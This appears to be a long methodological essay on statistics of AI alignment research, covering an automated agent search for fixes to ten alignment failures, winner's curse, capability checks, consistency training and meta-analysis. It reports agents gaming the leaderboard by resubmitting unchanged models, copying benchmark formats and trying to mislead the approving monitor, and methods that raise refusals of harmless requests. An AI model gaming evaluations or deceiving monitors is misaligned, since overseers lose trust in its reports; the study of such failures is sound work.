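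*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee how the model will behave after an update. Two models can give identical answers to every question, yet a small update on harmless data can make one unsafe and leave the other safe. Bakman and colleagues built such language models deliberately, which shows that they can exist but not how often ordinary training produces them. Developers can still test an updated model directly, but they need to repeat the safety tests after each update and check again whether the model recognises the test.

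## An automated search for fixes to ten alignment failures

Picking the best score from repeated tests also favours lucky results, and the problem grows when software tries hundreds of methods. Chen and colleagues had AI agents propose 1,601 training methods for ten alignment failures, and used several layers of testing to check whether the improvements were real.

### How the search worked

For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked an open model that had plenty of room to improve. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method, wrote a short description of it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A leaderboard ranked every method, and the agents could copy and extend each other's code.

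The rules barred agents from using any benchmark's questions and from training the model on a stronger model's answers, which would have been an easy way to improve it. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read each program before it ran and rejected any that broke the rules.

### What each test was for

Researchers often use optimisation tests to guide the search, a validation test to choose among the leading candidates, and a final, held-out test to measure the chosen one.

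| Test | How Chen and colleagues used it |
|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks for each failure | Optimisation: agents saw their scores but not the questions |
| Three capability benchmarks | Screening: a method that clearly damaged the model scored nothing |
| One hidden benchmark for each failure | Validation: it chose among the leading methods |
| Conversations run by Petri, an auditing tool | Final test |
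| The same method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Test of transfer to another model |

The hidden benchmark had to test the same problem with different material, but the material differed more for some problems than for others. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the agents optimised on text tasks and the hidden benchmark tested an agent with tools. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used unseen games from the same collection the agents had optimised on.

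Petri is less like the benchmarks. An auditor model invents a scenario meant to bring out the failure and talks to the tested model for one, three or five turns. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so its blind spots could affect both the scenarios and the scores.

Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, which was used to help choose the method for the final tests. On Petri, the trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The method at the top of each leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and that result is free of this selection.

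### The share of the gap closed

Chen and colleagues measured each improvement as a share of the distance to a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

In the earlier honesty example, a rise from 60% to 70% closes 10 of the 40 missing points, or 25%. A rise from 90% to 92.5% also closes 25%. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies noise. With 200 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, a fifth of the remaining gap. The study left out benchmarks on which the original model scored above 90%.

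To combine the benchmarks for one failure, the agents' score used the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and, for three benchmarks, takes the cube root. In these invented results, the ordinary average prefers the method that neglects one benchmark, and the geometric mean prefers the balanced one:

| Shares closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
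| 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 80%, 80%, 1% | 54% | 19% |
| 80%, 80%, 0% | 53% | 0% |

An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has the best result for each failure:

| Failure | Model | Methods tried | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | Qwen 2B | 44 | 96% | Qwen, 2× |
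| Deception | Gemma 2B | 163 | 82% | Gemma, 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | 151 | 79% | Qwen, 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 152 | 67% | Olmo, 1.8× |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 170 | 60% | Phi, 2× |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 209 | 57% | Phi, 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 162 | 41% | Phi, 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 200 | 40% | Llama, 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 188 | 39% | Phi, 2× |
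| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | Qwen 2B | 221 | 26% | Qwen, 2× |

(The counts add up to 1,660, slightly more than the 1,601 methods reported elsewhere in the paper.)

The gains held on all ten larger models. Four of these came from a different family, and gains there are better evidence of generality than gains on larger models from the same family. Each result came from a new model trained with the chosen recipe, so luck in the original training run could not have affected it.

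The percentages depend on the benchmarks and the starting scores, so they don't rank how well the agents solved each problem. For sycophancy, the overall figure of 26% is also a geometric mean of uneven results. The best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies only about 8% on the third. If the model started at 50% on that benchmark, closing 8% of the gap would be a gain of 4 points, too small to detect reliably with 200 questions.

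### Optimising a single benchmark

To see whether using several benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. They then tested the winning method on the rest of the set:

| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimised) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
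| InjecAgent (the usual hidden benchmark) | 69.4% |

They conclude that the method had learned something specific to one benchmark. This fits the two Tensor Trust results but not the last row, where the gain carried over almost completely to InjecAgent, which has a different format. Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent may have more in common with each other than with Tensor Trust, which comes from an online game. A researcher who had checked only one benchmark would have thought that the method generalised well if it was InjecAgent, or that it failed if it was Tensor Trust.

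A larger experiment on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents, with each team optimising for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three scores it had not been optimised for, the average change was within 0.03 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1.

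One of the three scores in that average is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, according to a figure caption in Chen and colleagues' web version. A model that refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones could therefore show no change in the average. Still, at most one of the three scores rose for each winning method, so none of them made the model safer on both unseen jailbreak tests.

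### The best of 150 scores

The highest score in a long search is probably too high because of the winner's curse, even if every method is legitimate and every test is fair. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise. Each score has about a 0.5% chance of being more than 2.6 standard errors above its true value. The chance that at least one of the 150 is that far above is 1 − 0.9953¹⁵⁰, or about 50%, so the best score is typically about 2.6 standard errors too high.

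The benchmarks in the study had about 200 questions on average. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error on one such benchmark is 3.5 points, so the best of 150 equally good methods would appear to gain about 9 points by luck, or 18% of the gap. On the ordinary average of three such benchmarks, the apparent gain would be about 11% of the gap. That is far too little to explain the 82% result for deception, but it could account for a noticeable part of a result like 26%.

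The real bias is probably smaller than 2.6 standard errors. All the methods were tested on the same questions, so an easy set would have raised every score, not just the winner's. The methods also differed in quality, so some of the winner's lead was real. If true quality varied as much as the noise, the winner's score would be a little under 2 standard errors too high.

Plots of a search can make the winner's curse harder to notice. Chen and colleagues plot the best score so far, which can never fall. Even if all the methods were equally good, the plotted score would rise to about 1.5 standard errors above their true score after 10 attempts and 2.6 after 150.

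The winner's curse also affects Chen and colleagues' comparison of the agents with people. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven failures that these ideas covered. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try again about 150 times. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the highest of these noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards, and they do not treat the comparison as direct.

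Retesting methods from different parts of the leaderboard shows how well high rankings hold up. For two failures, the researchers ran 100 Petri conversations with each of four trained models. Lower scores indicate safer behavior.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
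| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middling method helped almost as much as the winner. This could be because the winner's score was partly luck, because the benchmarks stop distinguishing between good methods, or because small models can't become much safer. Chen and colleagues note that four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the gains level off. The table also shows that a method can score slightly above zero on the benchmarks and still make the model worse, as the bottom deception method did.

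### Resubmitting an unchanged method

Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. After each run, a monitor read the records of all the attempts. It found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score. One agent, in its reasoning, described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, agents wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 they tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Some cases fall into more than one category.

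Resubmission was the only form of cheating that worked. One resubmission of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating attempts became the reported method for any of the ten failures.

The best score is about 1.5 standard errors too high whether one model is submitted ten times or ten equally good methods are submitted once each. Catching cheats therefore removes only the deliberate part of the problem. A leaderboard could remove the incentive to resubmit by averaging all scores from the same model instead of keeping the highest. For honest searches, researchers can retrain the winner and evaluate it on a held-out test.

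The count of 39 is a minimum, since it includes only what the monitor caught. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, reports that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and that it was hard to predict when they would. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

### A capability check that noise can pass

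Training that makes a model safer can also make it less useful, so Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 requests with precise instructions (IFEval). They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests was entirely below the original model's interval.

For two intervals to separate, the drop has to exceed half the width of one plus half the width of the other. With equal standard errors, that is 3.92 standard errors of one score, while an ordinary unpaired test needs only 2.77. Less data makes the intervals wider and the check easier to pass. For a model that scores about 70%, the method fails only if the measured drop exceeds these values:

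| Questions in the check | Drop needed to fail (points) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 25 |
| 200 | 13 |
| 800 | 6 |
| 3,200 | 3 |

The best methods passed the check, but scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

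Instruction-following scores dropped in all ten models, and together these drops are significant even though none was large enough to fail the check. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, all ten scores would move in the same direction only about 0.2% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because the models answered the same requests and several started from the same original model, but a real loss is still by far the best explanation.

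A paired test would have been stricter with the same data. Even if the original and trained models differed on 40% of the 200 requests, a 10-point drop would have a standard error of 4.4 points and would be significant. An equivalence test would be stricter still, because noise would make it harder to pass rather than easier.

Agents searching for a fix will also find the weak points in a check. A method whose true drop is right at the limit passes about half the time, so if the agents try many versions, one will usually pass.

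Anthropic nevertheless states in its summary of the study that the agents improved scores on the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". The paper's abstract originally read "preserving" and now reads "largely preserving", which is more accurate.

### Refusing more to look safer

The main searches tested one failure at a time, so a method could have made another failure worse without affecting its score. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two searches, each lasting a week, in which twelve agents worked on all ten failures at once. These searches used models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and Petri scores in place of benchmarks. They also added checks for refusals of harmless requests, increased awareness of being tested, incoherent answers and a significant worsening of any of the ten failures.

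All ten failures became less severe in both models. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Reducing one failure seldom made another much worse, and the check for losses rejected only two methods across both searches.

The main trade-off was between safety and helpfulness. In the search on the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected methods made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best of these had a combined safety score of 48, compared with 22 for the best method that passed.

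Even that winner barely passed the refusal check, which rated conversations from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10. Its average of 1.047 exceeded the limit of 1.024, but it passed because its confidence interval began at 1.024. The larger model's winner averaged 1.015 against a limit of 1.005, with an interval that began at 1.004. These increases in refusals are tiny in practice, but both winners would have failed if slightly more data had narrowed their intervals.

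In a further search, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best training set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. Petri was no longer an independent test, because the agent was optimising the Petri score and 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts. The result shows that training on a small dataset can produce a good score on this audit, but the comparison with the released model favours the agent.

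### A method that weakens one failure and strengthens another

Training against one failure can do more damage elsewhere than these searches suggest. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. In one method, the model first answers a plain question. Researchers then add a misleading cue, such as the user's wrong answer, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. Another method trains the model's internal activity to stay the same when the cue is present.

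Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to show one of four failures, then applied the training. These are the results of the two versions for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, with 20 runs per cell. A positive change means more misbehaviour.

| Failure built into the model | Matching answers: change (points) | Runs that improved | Matching internal activity: change (points) | Runs that improved |
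|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | 95% | −55.2 | 100% |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow bad training | −17.5 | 95% | −17.2 | 95% |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern | −13.2 | 70% | +9.5 | 30% |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | 35% | +18.8 | 10% |

A developer who tested only for reward hacking would have seen a large improvement and had no reason to worry about sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy is well established for the version that matches internal activity, but for the version that matches answers, sycophancy improved in 7 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance.

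Africa and Mani suggest that training a model to agree with itself strengthens whatever the model does reliably. Their sycophantic models praised the user in much the same way each time, so the plain answers used as targets often contained that praise too. Reward hacking took many forms and was easier to disrupt.

They also tried something like a sham control, training a model on its own answers without selecting or scoring them. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy about the same. So some of the benefit of methods that generate new training answers comes from retraining on the model's own output, while the increase in sycophancy seems to come from how those methods select or revise the answers.

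Each model had only one built-in failure, so most of these results show that the same method can help one model and harm another. The clearest evidence of a side effect within a single model comes from StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests. None of the models had this as its built-in failure, but the average score rose from 0.003 before the training to 0.113 afterwards, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs.

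The harm depends heavily on the starting model. In Llama base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the methods increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. In the instruction-tuned versions, the average change was −0.2 points. Irpan and colleagues had earlier reduced sycophancy with the same kind of training. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the fact that Irpan's models usually gave sound answers to the plain questions.

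The agents' best method against deception was a form of consistency training that taught a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to keep its own answer under pressure. The model was already instruction-tuned, and the agents included examples in which the added statement was true so that the model would not learn to contradict everything. Both are reasons to expect less harm, but the agents did not measure the other nine failures in the deception search.

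Chen and colleagues cite *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) as a warning about extending their work to problems without good benchmarks. The paper argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them. Chen and colleagues avoided some of that danger by using benchmarks to judge which methods worked, but benchmarks only measure the failures that someone thought to include.

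## Treating models and tasks as samples

A study of an alignment method covers a few models and a few benchmarks, but most readers care about other ones. To predict results for those, researchers have to treat the tested models and tasks as they treat the questions on a benchmark, as a sample from a larger population. Ji and colleagues' test of one trained corrector on 11 upstream models is large enough to try this. These are Aligner-7B's net win rates for helpfulness on HarmfulQA, in per cent:

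| Family | Net win rates | Family average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Beaver-7B 8.9, Alpaca-7B 38.2, Vicuna-7B 12.0, Vicuna-13B 21.9, Vicuna-33B −1.0, Llama2-7B-Chat −5.7, Llama2-13B-Chat 15.5, Llama2-70B-Chat −6.6 | 10.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 16.3, GPT-3.5 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 69.4 | 69.4 |

The 11 net win rates average 16.1 points, with a standard deviation of 21.9. Each comes from about 700 questions and has a standard error of about 3 points. Noise within each model's result therefore explains about 2% of the variance, and the rest is real variation between models.

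### The average model and the next model

If the 11 models were a random sample, two different intervals would follow from these figures:

- 95% confidence interval for the average model: 16.1 ± 2.23 × 21.9 / √11, or about 1 to 31
- 95% prediction interval for one new model: 16.1 ± 2.23 × 21.9 × √(1 + 1/11), or about −35 to 67

(The multiplier is 2.23 and not 1.96 because 11 results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.)

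The confidence interval supports the claim that Aligner helps on average. A developer who wants to attach Aligner to a particular model needs the prediction interval, which includes a large loss as well as a very large gain. Under the same assumptions, the next model has about a one in four chance of a negative result.

The two intervals respond differently to more data. The table assumes that the average and the standard deviation stay the same.

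| Models tested | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 to 31 | −35 to 67 |
| 44 | 9 to 23 | −28 to 61 |
| 1,100 | 15 to 17 | −27 to 59 |

Testing more models makes the estimate of the average more precise, but a new model will still differ from that average by as much as models usually do. Adding questions helps even less, since unlimited questions for each of the 11 models would shrink the prediction interval by about half a point at each end.

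Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials of one treatment from different hospitals. Their usual formula, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* sets it out, is:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, without the noise in each trial, and SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t depends on the number of trials. For Aligner, the formula also gives about −35 to 67.

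The formula assumes that the true effects are normally distributed, and Claude 2's result is a reason to doubt this. A prediction interval calculated from the other ten models runs from about −21 to 43, well below Claude 2's 69.4.

A single 95% prediction interval may also cover far fewer than 95% of the true effects, and readers can't tell from the interval whether it does. The 95% is meant to be an average over many repetitions. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated reviews of 3 to 100 trials in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. With few trials, most of the intervals covered nearly all of the true effects, so the average can be 95% even when some intervals cover far fewer.

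### Eleven models from three families

Ji and colleagues tested well-known models that were available at the time, not a random sample of language models. The prediction therefore applies at best to a new model that is "sufficiently similar" to those tested, the condition in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. Formally, the models must be exchangeable, which means that before seeing any results, we should have no reason to expect a larger or smaller gain from the new model than from the others. That may be true of another chat model from 2023, but it isn't true of a far more capable model from 2026.

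The 11 models are also related. Eight descend from Meta's Llama models, as does Aligner-7B itself, which Ji and colleagues built on Llama2. If related models respond to correction in similar ways, each one adds less information than an unrelated model would. When every pair in a group of n models has the same correlation r, their average is only as precise as an average over this many independent models:

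effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Eight models whose results have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent models. In the extreme case where each family counts as a single result, the sample is three net win rates, 10.4, 12.4 and 69.4. The 95% confidence interval for the average across families then runs from about −53 to 114, although a net win rate can't exceed 100. Three families are too few to support any claim about families in general.

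The truth probably lies between these extremes, because the eight Llama descendants have results from −6.6 to 38.2. Evidence on how alike related models are comes mostly from studies of their errors:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Individually accurate models also have more strongly correlated errors.
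- *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares 17 models that answer questions about images. Their accuracy on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. By one measure, the 17 models carried as much information as fewer than three independent voters.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers up to 15 models that estimated unknown quantities. Different models' errors were again strongly correlated on most of the data sets, but pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs.

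So choosing models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. But these studies measure whether models fail on the same questions, and models that do could still respond differently to the same training or correction. The random-reward experiments are more direct evidence of how models respond to training, since the Qwen models mostly improved and the Llama models mostly didn't.

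A model's family name doesn't always reveal its ancestry, since many developers fine-tune other companies' models and few publish full training details. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers family trees from outputs alone. Its method treats the tokens that models produce in a given context as geneticists treat variants of a gene, and it recovered the known families among open models, including Llama. Researchers could use such a tree to choose models that are as distantly related as possible.

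### Comparing results across data sets

Averaging net win rates over models assumes that a 10-point gain means the same thing for each model. Averaging over different benchmarks is harder to justify. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, warns that such averages are meaningless if the scores aren't comparable, and that one extreme result can dominate them. Demšar also stresses that the sample size is the number of data sets, however many examples each contains.

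The sign test avoids averaging by counting only wins and losses. For Aligner, each upstream model counts as one data set. Eight of the 11 results are positive, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time. Demšar's table of thresholds requires nine wins out of 11. The table is labeled two-sided, but its values fit a one-sided test. In a two-sided test, nine wins give a p-value of 6.5%, so the threshold at the 5% level is ten.

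The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the order of the results by size:

1. Rank the results from smallest to largest, ignoring the signs.
2. Add up the ranks of the gains and the ranks of the losses separately.
3. Calculate how often random signs would make the smaller sum at least this small.

Aligner's three losses (−1.0, −5.7 and −6.6) are the three smallest changes in absolute size, so their ranks add up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The ranks of the eight gains add up to 60. If the signs were random, the smaller of the two sums would be 6 or less only 1.4% of the time.

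The Wilcoxon test finds a significant improvement in the same 11 numbers, but the sign test does not. A paired t-test, which uses the sizes of the differences, gives a p-value of about 3%. The results differ because Aligner's gains were larger than its losses. The Wilcoxon result is more relevant to a claim about overall benefit, but the sign test is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether Aligner helps most models. All three tests treat the models as independent, so shared ancestry makes all three p-values too small.

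Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two methods. In experiments with groups of ten real data sets, it detected differences more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test was much weaker than both. But no test has much power with very few data sets. With five tasks, gains on all five still give a two-sided p-value of 6.3% in both the sign test and the Wilcoxon test.

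Demšar argues against counting only the wins that are significant on their own, as some researchers do. If one method beat another on each of 1,000 data sets, luck could not explain all the wins, even if none of them was significant.

To compare three or more methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the methods on each data set, averages each method's ranks and checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. Ji and colleagues trained Aligners of three sizes, and the same 11 upstream models can serve as data sets for comparing them on helpfulness:

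| Aligner | Average net win rate | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 18.8% | 2.18 |
| 7B | 16.1% | 2.09 |
| 13B | 17.9% | 1.73 |

With N data sets and k methods, the Friedman statistic is:

12N / (k(k + 1)) × (sum of squared average ranks − k(k + 1)² / 4)

The test statistic is 1.27, with a p-value of about 50%. On this measure, the 11 models provide no evidence that one size of Aligner is generally better than another.

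### A term for each source of variation

These tests reduce each data set to one number. A mixed-effects model can use every question and separate the sources of variation. For a study of an alignment method on several models and tasks, it could be:

score = model + task + question + after × (average gain + extra gain for the model + extra gain for the task + extra gain for this model on this task + extra gain for the question) + noise

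The variable "after" is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The model, task and question terms outside the brackets describe scores before the change, and they cancel in a paired comparison. The terms in brackets matter for generalisation.

| Term | What researchers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Average gain | Whether the method helps overall |
| Extra gain for the model | How far the next model's gain may be from the average |
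| Extra gain for the task | How far the gain on the next task may be from the average |
| Extra gain for this model on this task | Whether a model that benefits on one task will benefit on another |
| Extra gain for the question | How much the result depends on the choice of questions |
| Noise | How much the result would change if the models answered again |

An analyst can treat models and tasks as fixed or random effects. With fixed effects, the analyst estimates a separate number for each tested model or task. With random effects, the analyst treats them as draws from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* says the purpose of random effects is to generalise beyond the cases tested. Neuroscientists use the term stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy for studies that, for example, show people a few pictures and then draw conclusions about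 all pictures of that kind without accounting for the choice of pictures. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that running one analysis by participants and another by pictures still gives too many false positives. Participants and pictures both have to be random effects in one statistical model.

Mandujano Reyes uses a simpler version for the six-model comparison described earlier, with questions from 14 subjects:

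score = average + model + subject + question within subject + noise

The subject and question terms are random and the model term is fixed, so the results apply only to those six models. That is appropriate for a leaderboard, but to claim that an alignment method works on other models, researchers need a random effect for each model's gain.

Leaving out a term can inflate the standard errors. When Mandujano Reyes first fitted the equation without the question term, the standard errors were about as large as without pairing. Adding the term brought them close to those of an ordinary paired test. Even then, the methods gave different results for one pair of models, whose p-value of 0.34% was slightly above the corrected limit of 0.33%.

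The equation also lacks a term that lets one model's lead vary between subjects. The subject term is the same for all six models, so it cancels in a comparison of any two. The standard errors are therefore suitable for these 14 subjects but probably too small for a claim about other subjects. Kotawala's results on the same benchmark show that a lead can vary this way, since one model's lead came mostly from certain subjects.

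A random slope lets an effect vary between models or subjects. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, explains that researchers can't separate a random slope from noise if they have only one observation for each combination. *DEPART* (2026), a study of 7 models in 54 languages, leaves out the interaction of model, benchmark and language for this reason. It does include a random slope for each model on how finely the model's tokenizer splits a language's words. The analysis can therefore show finer splitting helping one model and harming another, which a single average effect would hide.

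Ji and colleagues' table has only one net win rate for each model and measure, but the counts of wins, ties and losses supply an estimate of the noise. This makes it possible to split up the variation in Aligner-7B's results on the two safety sets, with 11 models and 4 measures:

| Source of variation | Estimated standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Differences between models | 14 |
| Differences between measures | 4 |
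| Particular combinations of model and measure | 12 |
| Noise in one net win rate | about 3 |

The combinations of model and measure vary almost as much as the models do, so a model's good result on one measure is only a moderate guide to its result on another. Vicuna-33B, for example, gained 51.0% in helpfulness on BeaverTails but lost 1.0% on HarmfulQA. The estimates of variation are rough, especially the 4 points for measures, which comes from two traits on two sets of questions.

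### More questions or more models

The same estimates show what extra testing would achieve. The variance of the average gain is the sum of each source's variance divided by the number of times the study samples that source. With M models and T measures, this gives:

variance = model variance / M + measure variance / T + combination variance / (M × T) + noise variance / (M × T)

The next table applies it to three designs, all with four measures. The middle columns show how much each source adds to the variance.

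| Models | Questions per result | Models | Measures | Combinations | Noise | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 700 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 11 | 7,000 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 5.1 |
| 44 | 175 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

Asking ten times as many questions would barely change the standard error. Spreading the original number of comparisons over 44 models would cut it by about 40%, provided that the additional models were no more closely related than the first 11.

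Public leaderboards for AI agents have the same limitation. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the variation in 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. It measures a ranking's reliability as the share of variance that comes from lasting differences rather than test conditions. Rankings of complete agents had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 on individual benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models regardless of scaffold.

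More tasks couldn't fix this. As the number of tasks grows, reliability approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = model variance / (model variance + model–scaffold variance / number of scaffolds)

If the two variances are equal and a benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. On the real benchmarks, most of which had only two scaffolds, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. They caution that a new benchmark isn't always more useful than extra tasks, because the benchmarks have to be similarly informative.

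The result of a study of an alignment method should not depend on the upstream model, just as results in these leaderboards should not depend on the scaffold. A study with only two upstream models gives limited evidence that its result holds for other models, however many prompts it uses.

### Seventy-seven tests at once

Researchers often also want to know which individual results are real. Aligner-7B's table has 77 results, covering 11 models on 7 measures. If Aligner had no effect and Ji and colleagues tested each result at the 5% level, they should expect about four false positives (77 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 98%.

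Real tests on the same models and questions are correlated, so false positives are more likely to occur together. The expected number of false positives stays at four, but the chance of at least one is lower than if the tests were independent. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

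Aligner clearly has an effect, since 72 of the 77 results are positive, but singling out small gains is risky. For example, Llama2-70B-Chat's 2.4% gain in harmlessness on BeaverTails has a p-value of 2.7% in McNemar's test. An author who searched the table for significant results would include it, although it could easily be one of the four or so that 77 tests at the 5% level would be expected to produce by chance.

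Three common corrections set stricter limits. Suppose a researcher tests a new training method on five measures and puts the p-values in order:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| 2.4% | 1% | 1.67% | 3% |
| 4.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 30% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| **Significant results** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

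Without a correction, four results would be significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. For each of Aligner's 77 results, the limit would be 0.065%, far below the 2.7% for Llama2-70B-Chat.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.4% and 1.1% pass, but 2.4% is above 1.67%, so it and all larger p-values fail. Holm's correction needs no extra assumptions, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's except simplicity.

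The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The limit is 1/5 of 5% for the smallest p-value, 2/5 of 5% for the next, and so on. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. In the example, the largest p-value within its limit is 2.4%. If the third and fourth p-values were 3.2% and 3.8%, the first four results would all be significant, because the fourth would be within its limit of 4%, even though the third would miss its limit of 3%.

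Demšar considers false discovery rates less suitable for comparing learning algorithms because researchers must choose an acceptable rate, but the usual 5% limit on the chance of any false positive is also a choice. Holm's correction suits a paper that names particular models or traits as improved. Benjamini-Hochberg is often better for finding harmful side effects, because missing a harm may be worse than raising a false alarm that a second test would expose.

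The choice of correction can change a published conclusion. In Chandrahas's reanalysis of the Llama 3 report, three gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after Holm's correction. The reported accuracies imply uncorrected p-values of roughly 2% to 3% for these gaps. All three would have been significant without a correction or under Benjamini-Hochberg.

Chandrahas's software library, evalci, offers both corrections. It takes a table with one row for each model's score on each question and applies the chosen correction to every pair of models, including pairs the user doesn't plan to report. It also implements:

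- Wilson, exact and bootstrap confidence intervals
- paired and unpaired significance tests, including McNemar's test
- confidence intervals that resample whole clusters of questions
- calculations of statistical power and of the number of questions needed

According to Chandrahas, these methods all existed already, and the library's contribution is to package them for language model tests. The library doesn't include a mixed-effects model, so researchers who want to predict the gain for an untested language model need other software, such as the lme4 package that Mandujano Reyes used.
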